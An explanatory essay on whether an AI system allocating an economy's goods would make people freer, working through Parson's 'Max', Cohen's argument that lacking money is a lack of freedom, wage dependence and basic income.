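# The argument that a benevolent AI allocator would expand people's real freedom

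## What does it mean to say an AI allocator would make people freer?

An AI allocator is an artificial intelligence system that wholly or largely decides who gets an economy's goods and services. No country has one. The idea is part of an old dispute over whether a society can plan its economy centrally, and what its members would lose if it did.

In *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI that runs the economy, the legal scholar Edward Parson (2020) finds two arguments in the twentieth-century case against central planning. The first concerns competence. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek held that planners could never gather the information that market prices carry, so planned economies would always suffer shortages and waste. The second concerns liberty, and holds that a state cannot control the means of production without infringing its citizens' rights. The economist Oskar Lange answered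 the argument about competence, and in an essay published posthumously in 1967 he wrote that computers had made the planning problem easy. Faster computers do not answer the argument about liberty, which Parson treats as independent of technology, though he adds in a note that extreme enough technical change might alter even this.

Some philosophers and socialists turn the liberty argument around. Markets, they say, limit freedom as well as protect it. Add full automation, a condition in which machines can do all economically necessary work, and their view leads to the claim that a benevolent AI allocator, meaning one that aims at people's good, would leave people freer than a free market does. In its strongest plain form the argument runs like this:

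1. Restriction: Markets restrict people as well as free them. Other people will stop a person without money from taking most of what she wants, and a person who lives by wages must obey an employer for much of her day.
2. Release: Guaranteed provision removes those restrictions. (Guaranteed provision means goods, services or money that a person receives by right, without having to work or pay for them.)
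3. Guarantee: In a fully automated economy, an AI allocator could secure such provision for everyone.
4. Balance: The options and independence that people gain outweigh the freedom to own, trade, hire and start a business that they lose.
5. Conclusion: A benevolent AI allocator would therefore make people freer overall.

The argument is that an AI allocator would give people more freedom than the market does, not that it would make them happier, richer or more equal. Freedom is the standard that the market's defenders themselves use. This makes the argument more interesting than the usual case for redistribution, but also easier to refute, since a society could be better in many ways under an allocator and still be less free.

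The Restriction premise fails if a person without money is merely unable to do things, not unfree to do them. Defending it also requires explaining why a worker who may quit counts as unfree, and establishing whether employers really govern the people they employ. The Release premise can be partly tested by looking at whether people choose and refuse more when welfare states take some basic needs out of the market or when experimenters give them cash. It also raises the questions of what people would be free to do if no one had to work, and how to measure that freedom. A leading candidate for the measure is Amartya Sen's notion of capability, a person's real opportunity to achieve the things she has reason to value.

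Guarantee depends on more than engineering, because a guarantee that the allocator could withdraw is weak. The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory counts people as unfree when they live at another's mercy, however kind the other is. Balance faces two objections. Libertarians argue that guaranteed provision requires constant interference with free exchange, and Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that rulers can coerce people in the name of those people's own "higher" freedom.

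### Five senses of freedom

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides often use the word "freedom" to mean different things. Suppose a cook named Maria has worked in someone else's restaurant for six years and would like to leave and open her own small restaurant.

She has full formal economic liberty, which is the legal right to own, trade, contract, hire and start a business, whatever one's means. The law would let her rent premises and hire a waiter even if she had no money in the bank.

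Berlin held that I have negative liberty "to the degree to which no human being interferes with my activity". Formal economic liberty is the part of negative liberty that concerns property and trade. Only interference by people counts, so someone who cannot jump ten feet into the air is not politically unfree for that reason. Maria's employer cannot lock her in and no official forbids her plan, so her negative liberty seems intact at first. Whether her lack of money should count against it is harder to say. Berlin thought the answer depended on a theory of why people are poor, and in particular on whether other people's arrangements keep them so.

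Berlin used "positive liberty" to mean being one's own master. In Maria's case, the question is whether her decision is really her own. She directs her own life if she stays because she has thought it over and likes the kitchen. She does so less if she stays because her father settled the matter when she was nineteen and she has never felt able to reopen it, even though nobody is interfering with her now.

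An AI allocator could make people free in one of these senses but not the other. Berlin pointed out that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a wide area of personal freedom, since who governs people is logically separate from how far the government interferes with them. In a 1962 television interview, published alongside the drafts of *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he described the second sense of freedom as one in which the amount of control is comparatively unimportant, provided that people or their representatives exercise it. He saw no way of reconciling the two views. So an allocator that nobody chose might leave people almost entirely alone, while one under strict democratic control might direct their lives in detail, and people under either could reasonably be called free.

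Substantive freedom is the range of lives and actions actually open to a person, given her means, her health, the law and other people. Suppose Maria has enough savings to cover two months' rent, and her child's medical insurance comes with her job. She has full formal economic liberty but almost no substantive freedom to open a restaurant.

A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices and they can't control that power, even if it is never used. The owner of the restaurant where Maria works is a decent man who has never cut anybody's shifts out of spite. But Maria knows he could, so she laughs at his jokes and keeps quiet about her plan. On the negative view she has lost no freedom, because he hasn't interfered with her, but if freedom is the absence of domination, she is already unfree.

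According to the argument for an allocator, Maria would gain substantive freedom and escape the owner's power, but she would have less formal economic liberty. Someone who cares only about negative liberty, and who does not regard poverty as interference, will see only the loss. Someone who cares about domination will want to know whether the allocator would simply replace the owner as Maria's master.

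### Three regimes

"Freer" also needs a point of comparison. The comparison here is between three ways of running a hypothetical economy in which machines can already do all the necessary work.

Regime A is a market with no guaranteed income. People keep whatever they can earn, buy, inherit or persuade others to give them. Full automation changes this familiar arrangement because almost nobody needs to buy human labour any more. The owners of machines and land live well, while everyone else depends on family, charity, or the occasional customer who prefers a dish cooked by a human. Maria has the same economic rights as before but even fewer resources to exercise them.

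Regime B keeps the market and adds a large unconditional dividend, funded by taxes or a public share in the machines. Everybody regularly receives enough money to live well, with no test of means or effort. Maria can quit her restaurant job tomorrow. Apart from the tax, her formal economic liberty is unchanged. But what her dividend buys still depends on what other people choose to sell and at what price. If the good street corners are few and a handful of landlords own them, rents may rise along with everybody's dividend, which would transfer part of her new freedom to the landlords.

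In regime C, an allocator controls production and directly provides each person with a home, food, care, tools and other things as a right. People keep personal belongings, but private ownership of factories, farms and commercial premises largely disappears, and with it most hiring and trading for profit. If Maria asks for a kitchen and a room with ten tables, her request is decided by the allocator's rule for such requests. If she gets them, she may cook for anyone who comes, but she probably cannot charge them, hire staff or sell the place.

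Comparing C only with A overstates the case for the allocator, because under full automation A is so bad for people without capital that almost any guaranteed provision would look liberating. Maria can refuse the restaurant owner in B just as well as in C. Premises 1 and 2, even if both are true, therefore support guaranteed provision in general but not yet an allocator in particular. To support an allocator, the argument must show that C offers some freedom that B cannot. C might give people secure access to things that money doesn't reliably buy, such as housing in a crowded city. It might match provision to need, so that a severely disabled person gets far more than an equal share of cash would pay for. Or it might prevent a small class of owners from turning wealth into power over everybody else. However, money lets Maria buy something no allocator thought of, without having to explain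 why she wants it.

All three regimes assume full automation. The Remote Labor Index tests how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model, released in November 2026. However, the projects are well-defined pieces of digital work, and Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on such tests would not imply that AI could do a digital profession from end to end.

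### Parson's "Max"

How much freedom people lose to an allocator depends on what it decides. Parson works this out for an imaginary AI he names Max, which has unlimited computing power but not unlimited data. He then sets the limits of Max's job.

Max governs production but not consumption. People still choose what to eat and wear and where to go on holiday, partly because Parson thinks these choices are too close to basic liberty to give up, and partly because Max needs to observe free choices to learn what people want. Scarcity remains because materials and the environment set limits, and because some goods, such as high social status, are scarce by nature. People therefore still use money and face prices and a budget. Parson does not propose full automation, so some people still work, though far fewer than today.

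He then describes three versions. "Quantity Max" works like an old-fashioned planning ministry. It sends each firm its workers, capital and materials and tells it how much to produce. Parson thinks this scheme fails even with unlimited computing power, which makes the totals all match, because human managers have information that Max lacks and interests of their own. They can skimp on quality, skim off supplies or mistreat their staff wherever they can hide it.

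"Price Max" sets prices and lets firms decide what to buy and make. The idea goes back to Lange, who showed that planners could in principle use calculated prices to reach the same efficient result as a competitive market. He proposed that they find those prices by trial and error. He left wages and consumer goods to the market, but Price Max sets these too. Managers can now profit from running a firm well, which removes many of the bad incentives, but Max has to calculate every price in the economy and suppress the black markets where people would trade at other prices.

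Parson's favourite is "Pigovian Max", named after the taxes that the economist Arthur Pigou proposed on goods that harm third parties. Buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do now, and Max then adds a tax or a subsidy. If two firms agree on 100 for a load of coal whose smoke will do 40 worth of damage to the neighbours, Max adds a tax of 40, and the buyer decides whether the coal is worth 140. Max would also recover the excess profits that firms make from market power. It could even raise revenue without discouraging any trade. If a buyer would pay up to 10 and the seller would accept 6, Max can take 2 and both still gain. To do this, Max must know the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept, and Parson admits that this requires aggressive scrutiny of each citizen's preferences.

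Parson concedes that any version of Max is an instrument of central coercion over market transactions, though the degree varies greatly. Quantity Max compels production and exchange, and might compel labour, so he rejects it on grounds of liberty as well as incentives. Price Max compels no one to trade but dictates the terms. Pigovian Max resembles a comprehensive sales tax, and since liberal democracies already levy sales taxes, Parson infers that it need not be an impermissible restriction of liberty. He adds the conditions that the burdens must be proportionate to the public aims and that people need explanations, independent review and a way to correct mistakes.

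The analogy with a sales tax holds only while Max charges everyone alike. A sales tax does not depend on who the shopper is, but Max could set a separate adjustment for each person and each purchase. Parson warns that if Max may fine a firm because its managers make workers miserable, somebody will soon want it to charge more to people who are grumpy or who hold an unpopular religion. He writes that Max could exercise an "unassailable, individualized tyranny" by pricing a person's labour and everything she buys, without forbidding her anything.

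Parson expects a great improvement for workers. Once few people have jobs, wages can no longer be the main way of sharing out income, so some other system has to do it. If that system is acceptable, losing a job is no longer a catastrophe, and employers can no longer rely on the threat of dismissal. Firms will still give orders and dismiss people, but they will have to make work attractive enough for people to choose it, which limits how badly they can treat anyone. However, almost all of this freedom comes from the income system rather than from Max. Parson assumes that system but declines to design it, saying it might rest on Max, market forces or something else. His reasoning therefore gives good support to Release, the premise that guaranteed provision frees people, but almost none to Guarantee, the premise that an AI could secure that provision.

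This also makes Parson's three versions hard to place among the regimes. Quantity Max is closest to C, at least in production, though its consumers still use money. Price Max falls between C and the market regimes, because private firms survive but under prices they did not agree to. Pigovian Max is regime A with corrections, or regime B if the income system, which Parson leaves open, turns out to be a large dividend for everyone. He finds Pigovian Max the easiest to reconcile with liberty, but it allocates the least of the three and is barely an allocator at all. That should worry anyone who hopes to defend C on grounds of freedom.

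Parson also doesn't take Max's benevolence for granted. Max needs a definition of social welfare to aim at, and Parson suggests that a democracy could approximate one by choosing four settings: how much to dislike inequality, how much weight to give the future, how cautious to be about risk, and how to trade material consumption against things like a clean environment. Anyone who could tilt that definition even slightly in their own favour would gain unprecedented power, and Max's apparent neutrality might hide the change. Limiting the political choice to four broad settings makes this harder. But many technical steps lie between those settings and the price of a meal. Few voters would ever look at these steps, and Parson expects that plenty of people would want to influence them quietly.

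## Is a person without money unfree or only unable?

Maria cannot open her restaurant because she cannot pay the rent. The Restriction premise counts this as a loss of freedom. But many philosophers who would tax the rich to help her would still say that she is as free as anyone to rent the premises and only lacks the means. G. A. Cohen's *Freedom and Money* (2001) tries to show that they are wrong. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford and a former student of Berlin's, developed the essay from a lecture he gave in Berlin's memory in 1998.

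He sets out the view he is attacking like this:

1. Interference by other people reduces a person's freedom, but a lack of means does not.
2. To lack money is to lack means, not to suffer interference.
3. So a person is no less free for being poor.
4. The primary task of government is to protect freedom.
5. So relieving poverty is no part of government's primary task.

Cohen associates the whole argument with the political right. Berlin and the liberal philosopher John Rawls accepted its claim that poverty leaves freedom intact, but they refused to conclude that government may neglect the poor, because they thought other things mattered as much as freedom. Berlin therefore praised Roosevelt's New Deal as a compromise between individual liberty and economic security. Cohen also admired the New Deal, but thought this description conceded too much. In his view, people who were already secure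 may have lost some liberty, but those who became more secure typically gained some, because they faced fewer obstacles.

The usual left-wing reply is to ask how anyone can be free to do what she is unable to do. Cohen sympathized with this, but in the essay he accepts his opponents' definition of freedom as the absence of interference and doesn't dispute their claim about the task of government. He denies only that lacking money is merely a lack of means. This makes his argument hard to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on stretching the word "freedom".

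### The train to Glasgow

An able-bodied woman wants to visit her sister in Glasgow but cannot save the fare. She can get to the station and walk to the train, but if she boards without a ticket, the conductor will put her off, by force if necessary. A paralysed man who cannot walk across a square is in a different position. Nobody would stop him if he recovered and tried, so Cohen is willing, for the sake of argument, to call him free to cross it. The woman has no such disability and lacks only the fare, which would keep the conductor from removing her.

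She may never meet the conductor, because she knows she would be stopped and stays at home. Cohen treats being liable to interference as a form of interference. That seems fair, since otherwise a law that everybody obeyed out of fear would restrict nobody.

Jacobin's *A Lack of Money Means a Lack of Freedom* (2023) retells the story with an American traveller. In one version the government's No Fly List keeps the traveller off the plane, and in the other poverty does. Cohen makes a similar comparison between an airline that blocks a passenger without a ticket and a state that blocks a passenger without a passport. The airline can keep people off its planes only because the police will back it up, and private individuals can also make someone unfree by blocking their way. Both points count against the objection that only government restrictions reduce freedom.

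Nobody may walk out of a department store with a sweater she has not paid for, but a rich woman is free to take it by paying, while a poor woman is not free to take it at all. Money is not always enough, since the shop must also be willing to sell and the customer must be old enough to make a contract. Cohen replies that these conditions apply to rich and poor alike, so they cannot explain the difference between them. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) supports his view here, calling purchasing power "a very reliable indicator" of how far others will stop you.

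Berlin accepted that poverty caused by other people's arrangements can make a person unfree, but only in a limited way. He later explained that a man kept poor like this had lost the freedom to earn, but still had the freedom to rent a room in an expensive hotel, even though he could not use it. Cohen thinks the interference happens when others stop someone who cannot pay, whatever made her poor. A woman without the train fare may be poor because of an unjust economy or because she gambled away her savings, and the conductor will put her off the train in either case.

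Friedrich Hayek's narrower definition of freedom raises a harder objection. He counted only coercion as a loss of freedom, by which he meant subjection to another person's arbitrary will, and market forces can keep a person poor without anyone intending it. The conductor does intend to remove the woman from the train, but Hayek could say that a conductor who applies the same rule to every passenger is not acting arbitrarily and so does not coerce her. He could therefore accept that someone stops her while denying that this makes her unfree.

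In *Trains, Planes, and Automobiles*, Corey Robin (2016) found that the US Supreme Court, in a case about political spending, had reasoned rather like Cohen. The Court held that a legal ceiling on spending restricts expression, because almost every way of reaching a mass audience costs money. It compared the ceiling to letting people drive as far as they like "on a single tank of gasoline". A libertarian can condemn the ceiling without agreeing with Cohen, because the ceiling is a law. But the Court based its reasoning on the cost of speech, and a person who cannot afford the first tank has at least as much cause to complain.

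### Money as a ticket

The train case rests on a view about property. If Ann owns a field, she may walk across it undisturbed, but Bob can expect someone to stop him, because owning the field includes the right to keep everyone else off it. Cohen concludes that distributing property means distributing rights to interfere with others. If Ann offers the field for rent, Bob can pay to remove the interference he would otherwise face. Cohen thinks this is what money is for, so he refuses to class it with strength or intelligence.

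To show this, he imagines a society without money in which the state owns everything. Each person holds tickets listing what she may do, such as plough a certain field and keep the crop, or attend the opera. If she attempts something her tickets do not cover, armed force intervenes. Nobody would describe a person without an opera ticket as free to go but short of means, because the tickets record what each person is free to do.

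Cohen then makes the tickets more flexible. Each ticket now lists alternative combinations of actions instead of a single action, so its holder may do A and B, or B and C and D, or E alone. A sum of money works in much the same way. With £80 the woman might go to Glasgow, or buy the sweater and a good dinner, or buy a cheaper sweater and keep some money for next week. If the authorities kept these records on computers, her freedom would be the same whether the screen showed a very long list of permitted combinations or a bank balance.

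Money does not work exactly like a state ticket. The ticket guarantees entry, whereas a shopkeeper can turn away a customer with money or give something to a customer without it. So Cohen lets the officials who run the ticket society make a few exceptions, as often and with the same favouritism as private owners do. He thinks the remaining difference is small. Richard Branson's Virgin Trains might let the woman travel free, but she has little reason to expect it.

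This is convincing for sweaters and train seats, but less so for flats, jobs and loans, where owners care a lot about who is asking. A landlord who dislikes Maria's accent can refuse her money. Cohen observes in a note that laws against such refusals make money more like a guaranteed ticket. So the same £80 can give its holder more freedom in one legal system than in another, even if prices are the same.

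He says that every society grants some freedoms and withholds others. He wants to show that money is one way of doing this, which people overlook because a five-pound note does not have the permitted actions printed on it. He does not claim that the ticket society is more or less free than a market society.

### Does only unjust interference count?

A defender of markets can reply that the conductor does not reduce anyone's freedom, because the woman has no right to a seat she has not paid for. On this "moralised" definition, only interference that violates somebody's rights makes people unfree. The idea goes back at least to John Locke, who distinguished liberty from licence and held that a hedge which keeps us out of bogs and precipices hardly counts as confinement. Robert Nozick and other libertarians have used similar definitions.

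Cohen thinks that defining freedom as not having one's rights violated conflicts with ordinary language, since a police officer who arrests a trespasser makes him less free even when the arrest is justified. But his main objection is that the definition makes one popular defence of private property circular. According to that defence, we should respect private property because it protects freedom. But under this definition, we cannot tell whether a fence restricts anyone's freedom until we know whether the landowner has a right to put it there. The defender must therefore first justify property on some other ground, which makes the appeal to freedom redundant.

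An advocate of the allocator could misuse the definition just as easily. If she says that people have a right only to what the allocator assigns them, then no refusal by the allocator could make anyone unfree, and she could declare regime C perfectly free without looking at how anybody lives in it. Anyone who thinks this is cheating should object equally when a libertarian uses the same argument to defend landlords.

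Cohen admits that his argument will not move committed libertarians, who can keep their policies and defend them in other terms. But they lose the claim that redistribution is wrong because it sacrifices freedom. Peter Jones, in *Freedom and the Redistribution of Resources* (1982), reached much the same conclusion. If we define freedom as what people can do without being stopped, taking resources from one person for another either transfers freedom or leaves it unaffected. If we build moral rights into the definition, redistribution may conflict with freedom, but only because of the values we built in.

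### Liberty and what it is worth

Rawls said that poverty affects the *worth* of a person's liberty but not the liberty itself. On this view, Maria and her landlord have the same liberty to rent the premises, though hers is worth much less to her. Cohen finds this hard to reconcile with what Rawls wrote about vague laws. Rawls said that when people cannot tell what the law forbids, a reasonable fear of exercising their liberty restricts it. It would be odd if the fear of being stopped restricted liberty but the certainty of being stopped did not.

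The distinction between being unfree and being unable matters because it supports the structure of Rawls's theory. His first principle gives every citizen the same basic liberties, such as freedom of association, and his "difference principle" governs inequalities of wealth. The first principle has lexical priority, meaning that a society must satisfy it before turning to the second and may not trade basic liberties for wealth. If wealth also determines how free people are, it is no longer obvious why the liberties should come first.

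Blain Neufeld (2017), in *Freedom, money and justice as fairness*, defends Rawls but grants Cohen's point that lacking money means lacking freedom. He responds by adding a principle that takes priority over Rawls's two principles of justice, requiring society to meet everyone's basic needs first. Rawls had mentioned such a principle without developing it, writing that below a certain level of well-being and education "people simply cannot take part in society as citizens" (quoted in *Types of Justice*, 2018). In the 2016 *Interview on freedom, money, and justice as fairness*, Neufeld counts education and health care among these needs and stresses free time, since a person who is always working cannot think about how to vote.

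Neufeld argues that once these needs are met, all citizens have roughly equal freedom, whatever further inequalities exist. He accepts that all three principles shape people's freedom and calls Rawls's terminology infelicitous. He thereby concedes most of what Cohen wanted. His position also gives the Release premise a respectable liberal basis, because it makes guaranteed provision a condition of citizenship instead of something we give up liberty to get.

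But Neufeld keeps the special protection for basic liberties. A government that fed and housed everybody but censored the newspapers would fail his test. Cohen makes a related point about Berlin, who wrote that champions of the poor were liable to forget freedom itself. Cohen thinks Berlin's real fear was that they would care so much about the freedom that money brings that they would care too little about freedom of speech and assembly. Calling both "freedom" does not tell us how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

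### Does redistribution change the total?

If taxing a landlord to pay Maria moves freedom from him to her, the two of them together still cannot end up with more, according to Hillel Steiner, an egalitarian libertarian. A 1996 review of his book *An Essay on Rights*, republished in a *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory*, sets out his reasoning. For Steiner, a person is unfree to do something if and only if another person's action makes it impossible. He argues that being able to fetch a cold beer from the refrigerator does not make us freer than the ancient Athenians, because I can fetch my own beer but not the beer in anybody else's refrigerator. Each new can gives its owner a freedom and everyone else an unfreedom. Steiner concludes that there can be no absolute gain or loss of individual liberty, only changes in who has it, and he calls this the Law of Conservation of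 Liberty.

Steiner holds that two people can never have exactly the same freedom at the same time. His example is that Boris Becker and John McEnroe could not both have been free to win Wimbledon in 1990. The reviewer replies that each was free to concede a match between them, even though they could not both have conceded it. If that is right, rules of access can change the total amount of freedom. An unreserved bus seat is open to every passenger until somebody sits down, whereas a reserved seat is open to only one.

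The abolition of American slavery, the example in *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, is a harder test for Steiner's law. Abolition seems as clear an increase in freedom as any in history, but under Steiner's law it only redistributed freedom, because owners could no longer command other people's labour. Steiner could accept this and say that the distribution was what mattered. But anyone who cannot say that the United States became a freer country when slavery ended is probably not using the term "free country" as most people do.

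Ian Carter, who studied with Steiner, is more hopeful about measurement. In *A measure of freedom*, Carter (1999) points out that liberals who want to increase or equalise freedom assume that people can have more or less of it, and he asks what would make this true. Part of his answer is to count the combinations of actions open to a person instead of single actions. This explains how a fine restricts someone who could still break the law. She can park on the pavement or keep her £60, but not both. In an interview, *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021), he says that many right-wing libertarians have confused promoting freedom with enforcing property rights under the present distribution of resources.

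If we count the combinations of goods each person can buy, redistribution can change the total, though not always in the direction an egalitarian would like. Suppose a shop sells five kinds of goods at £20 each, and nobody wants two of the same kind. One customer has £100 and another has nothing. The rich customer can choose among 32 baskets, including the empty one, and the poor customer has only the empty one, for a total of 33. If the rich customer gives the poor one £40, they have 26 and 16 baskets to choose from, for a total of 42. But if the shop sells a hundred kinds of goods, the same transfer reduces the total from about 79 million to about 172,000, because most of the baskets the rich customer could buy before the transfer contained five items, and neither customer can now afford five.

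Few people would think a well-stocked shop justifies leaving one customer penniless. The example suggests that adding up everyone's options is a poor way to judge which society is freer, and that anyone arguing for the allocator should specify who gains options and which ones.

### The allocator's tickets

Regime C closely resembles Cohen's ticket society. The allocator keeps a record of what each person may use: a home, food, medical care, perhaps a kitchen and a room with ten tables. If Cohen is right, the Restriction premise is true, and Maria gains freedom in the market's own sense when the kitchen appears on her record. But she can use it in peace only because the allocator will keep other people out, including another cook who wanted the same corner. Chris Freiman presses this point against Cohen in *How Entrepreneurship and Private Enterprise Preserve Liberty*, an undated draft. He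 writes that if we share out sweaters by queue or lottery, somebody must still stop people from jumping the queue or taking a sweater without a winning number. Workers who own a train will also remove passengers who board without permission.

The Release premise needs a correction because guaranteed provision removes restrictions from the people who receive a thing but also restricts everyone else who might have used it.

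Full automation makes this problem less serious for some goods. Cohen notes that when a government gives one person a passport, nobody else loses a significant freedom, whereas a seat on a plane goes to one passenger at the expense of another. If machines could make sweaters at almost no cost, sweaters would become more like passports. The allocator could let anybody take them, and no one would have to guard them, though in regime A the owners might still do so. Providing goods that plentiful would reduce interference instead of shifting it from one person to another, but giving someone a corner site on a busy street would still mean keeping others off it, however good the machines were.

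Freiman also argues that capitalism permits both cooperative and independent work, while socialism permits only cooperative work. Bakers who own ovens under capitalism may pool them and run a cooperative, but a member of a cooperative bakery under socialism may not take his tenth of the equipment and set up on his own. Cohen's argument answers this well for regime A, because people who own no ovens have nothing to pool, and someone will stop them if they try to use another person's. The answer fails for regime B, because everybody's dividend would buy a share in an oven. Freiman mentions a universal basic income as a way to deal with poverty without collective ownership.

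The dividend is also a more general ticket than the allocator's entitlements. Maria can spend it on a restaurant, or change her mind in the spring and go to Glasgow instead. Under an allocator, she would have to return the kitchen and ask for the trip. The allocator could let people trade their entitlements, as Cohen supposes the holders of his tickets might, but the more freely they traded, the more the entitlements would work like money and the more regime C would resemble regime B.

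A penniless woman is hardly better off being turned away by a thousand separate shops than by one office. Having many owners matters more to someone with money to spend, because if one owner dislikes her, she can go to another. Cohen grants that many people will prefer an economy in which their freedom depends less directly on the state, though he adds that a market socialism with widely spread property might do even better by that measure.

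He also explains why a state ban is worse than a railway company's refusal, even when both keep the woman at home. The company only wants its fare, but when the state forbids her something that it should forbid no one, it passes judgment on her standing as a person. An allocator could refuse in either way. If Maria did not get her corner because there was only one and another cook's name came up first, she would be like someone who finds the train full. If the allocator had studied her plan and decided that she was not the sort of person who should run a restaurant, its refusal would be much closer to a ban, and she would have no other landlord to try.

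## Does needing a wage make workers unfree?

Maria is legally free to quit her job as a restaurant cook whenever she likes. But her savings cover only two months' rent, and unless she found another job in that time, she could no longer house and feed her child. Philosophers who call her unfree are referring to her wage dependence, meaning that she has no acceptable way to live except by selling her labour.

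Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* that employers can buy labour only from a worker who owns his capacity to work and has nothing else to sell. The worker must sell this capacity for limited periods, because a man who sold all of it at once would make himself a slave. Someone with leather, tools and enough food to last until a customer comes can sell boots, but someone without them can sell only his working time. Marx therefore called the wage labourer "free in the double sense", meaning free to sell his labour and also "free" of everything he would need to work for himself.

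Marx thought the freedom to sell one's labour was real. In a footnote he contrasted it with peonage in Mexico, where employers advanced money that workers repaid in labour. Children inherited these debts, so whole families in effect became other people's property. But he was sarcastic about how far the freedom to sell one's labour went. He called the labour market "a very Eden of the innate rights of man", where buyer and seller meet as equals, and then described the worker following his new employer to the factory as if expecting a hiding.

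He also insisted that this relation "has no natural basis". Nature does not produce owners on one side and people with only their labour on the other. If it did, wage dependence would be a misfortune like bad weather, and hard to call a loss of freedom in Berlin's negative sense.

### Force without a threat

A robber forces his victim to hand over her wallet by threatening to make her worse off, whereas an employer usually makes an offer and leaves Maria where she was if she refuses. G. A. Cohen argues that she can still be forced to accept, because people are forced to do something when they have no reasonable or acceptable alternative. They may still have other alternatives, as the robber's victim could choose to be shot. Cohen adds that nobody can be forced to do what she is not free to do. Force takes away the freedom *not* to do it. A Marxist can therefore agree that Maria is free to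 sell her labour and still say that she is forced to.

This definition needs a standard for what counts as acceptable, and that standard has to be some fixed level of food, shelter and health. If an alternative were unacceptable just because it was much worse than the offer, a rival restaurant could force Maria to move by offering her ten times her wage, which is absurd. Some cases will be disputed, such as moving back in with her parents, but losing her home is clearly unacceptable. Whether she enjoys her job doesn't matter. A cook who loves her job may still have no acceptable alternative to it, though she may not notice this until she stops loving it.

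Having no acceptable alternative is still not enough to make someone politically unfree. A sailor shipwrecked alone on an island must fish or starve, and nobody has taken away his freedom. Defenders of the market often say wage workers are in the same position, because people have always had to work to eat. But nobody stops the sailor from fishing, whereas if Maria planted potatoes on idle ground outside the town, its owner could have her removed. Robert Nozick answered that a worker in Maria's position still chooses voluntarily if everyone who narrowed her choices acted within their rights. This is the moralised definition of freedom again, and Cohen's charge of circularity applies here too.

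In a 1970s essay reprinted in his book *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), Cohen contrasted workers' legal rights with their actual power. The law forbids slavery and serfdom, so everyone has the right not to work for anyone, but only people with enough property can use that right. Most people, he wrote, cannot live "without subordinating themselves."

### The locked room

A few years later Cohen began to doubt that most workers were individually forced in this way. *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983) takes up an objection he associated with the political right, that workers do escape. Many immigrants came to Britain with almost nothing, worked extremely long hours, and ended up owning shops. Other workers who started no worse off could do the same, so they are not forced to go on selling their labour. Cohen accepted this argument. His reason was that there are more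 routes out of the working class than workers trying to take them, and he repeated it in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (1985) when the philosopher George Brenkert challenged him.

He thought something was still wrong, and used a thought experiment to show what. Ten people are in a room with one heavy locked door. On the floor is a key that any of them could pick up and, with considerable effort, use to open the door. But a jailer has fitted a device that lets only one person through and then closes the door for good. Suppose nobody tries to leave, perhaps because each is indifferent to getting out or unwilling to desert the others. Then each is free to leave, because nothing would stop her if she tried. But the ten are not free to leave together, and each remains free to leave only as long as none of the others does.

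Cohen called this collective unfreedom. A group suffers it when its members cannot all do something, even if any one of them could. He thought wage workers were collectively unfree because a capitalist economy has room for some of them to become shopkeepers or employers but could not survive if they all did. Some republican philosophers say that each prisoner is also individually unfree, because she is at the mercy of the others, any of whom could use up the only exit.

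Cohen may have conceded too much about individuals. Maria is free to leave the working class only if her route out is acceptable by the same standard as before. A single man who can sleep behind the shop counter for five years may have such a route, but a mother whose child's medical insurance comes with her job may not, even if many shops are for sale. If so, some workers are individually forced to sell their labour, even though others have escaped.

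### Gray's objections

The political philosopher John Gray thinks capitalist institutions promote freedom best. His paper *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom* separates three claims in Cohen's work: that private property makes workers unfree, that workers are collectively unfree, and that they are forced to sell their labour power.

The claim about private property does little on its own to support Cohen's argument because, as Freiman pointed out, other systems of property restrict people too.

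Gray's case against collective unfreedom draws on the social theorist Jon Elster's remark, which Cohen had quoted with approval, that such structures "pervade social life". The residents of a town cannot all be its dentist, for example. Cohen's illustration was a hotel with a hundred guests that runs a trip on a coach with forty seats. If only thirty guests want to go, all hundred are still collectively unfree to take the trip, but nobody minds. So collective unfreedom is not an injustice in itself, and Gray's objection holds. But missing a coach trip matters much less than spending most of one's waking life taking orders. Cohen can still say that workers' collective unfreedom is serious because of what it keeps them from doing. Counting exits is then no longer enough, and he has to defend a view about which freedoms matter most.

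Gray's remaining objection compares capitalism with socialism. He cites Hayek, who thought employees were freer when they had many possible employers, and quotes Jeffrey Reiman, who reached a similar conclusion by a rather Marxist argument. Reiman suggested that freedom may exist in the space between "a plurality of centers of power", and that state ownership could therefore leave people less able to resist force than capitalism does.

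This is a good argument against making the state the only employer, since a worker who offends it has nowhere else to go. But it does not show that Maria is free now. It also leaves out regime B, the market with a large dividend, which would keep the many employers that Hayek valued while giving everyone enough to live on without working for any of them. Supporters of the allocator have more reason to worry, because regime C reduces the number of centres of power.

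### Real freedom for all

If people are unfree because they have no acceptable alternative to a job, the obvious remedy is to give them an alternative. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs built a theory of justice around this idea in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). He held that a free society must enforce people's rights securely, ensure that each person owns herself, and give each person the greatest possible opportunity to do whatever she might want to do, with priority for the people who have least. Many libertarians would accept security and self-ownership. Van Parijs added opportunity because people need means as well as rights to be really free. His later summary, *Unjust inequalities* (2021), calls inequalities unjust when the people with the least real freedom have less than other institutions could sustainably give them.

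He does not measure opportunity by how satisfied people are. As Ian Gough explains in his review, *Justifying Basic Income* (1996), that measure would entitle people with expensive tastes to more than people who had learned to be content with little.

Van Parijs thinks this theory supports the highest basic income that a society can sustain. His best-known argument, reprinted in the anthology *Basic Income* (Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues, 2013), concerns two equally talented people he calls Crazy and Lazy. Crazy wants a high income and is willing to work for it, while Lazy would rather have free time. Each has a right to an equal plot of land, but Lazy doesn't want to farm, so he lets Crazy use his. If a plot is worth £50 a week, each is entitled to a grant of £50, and Crazy owes £100 for using both plots, so she pays Lazy a net £50. On this account, Lazy is not living off her work,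 because the £50 is what his own share of the land is worth.

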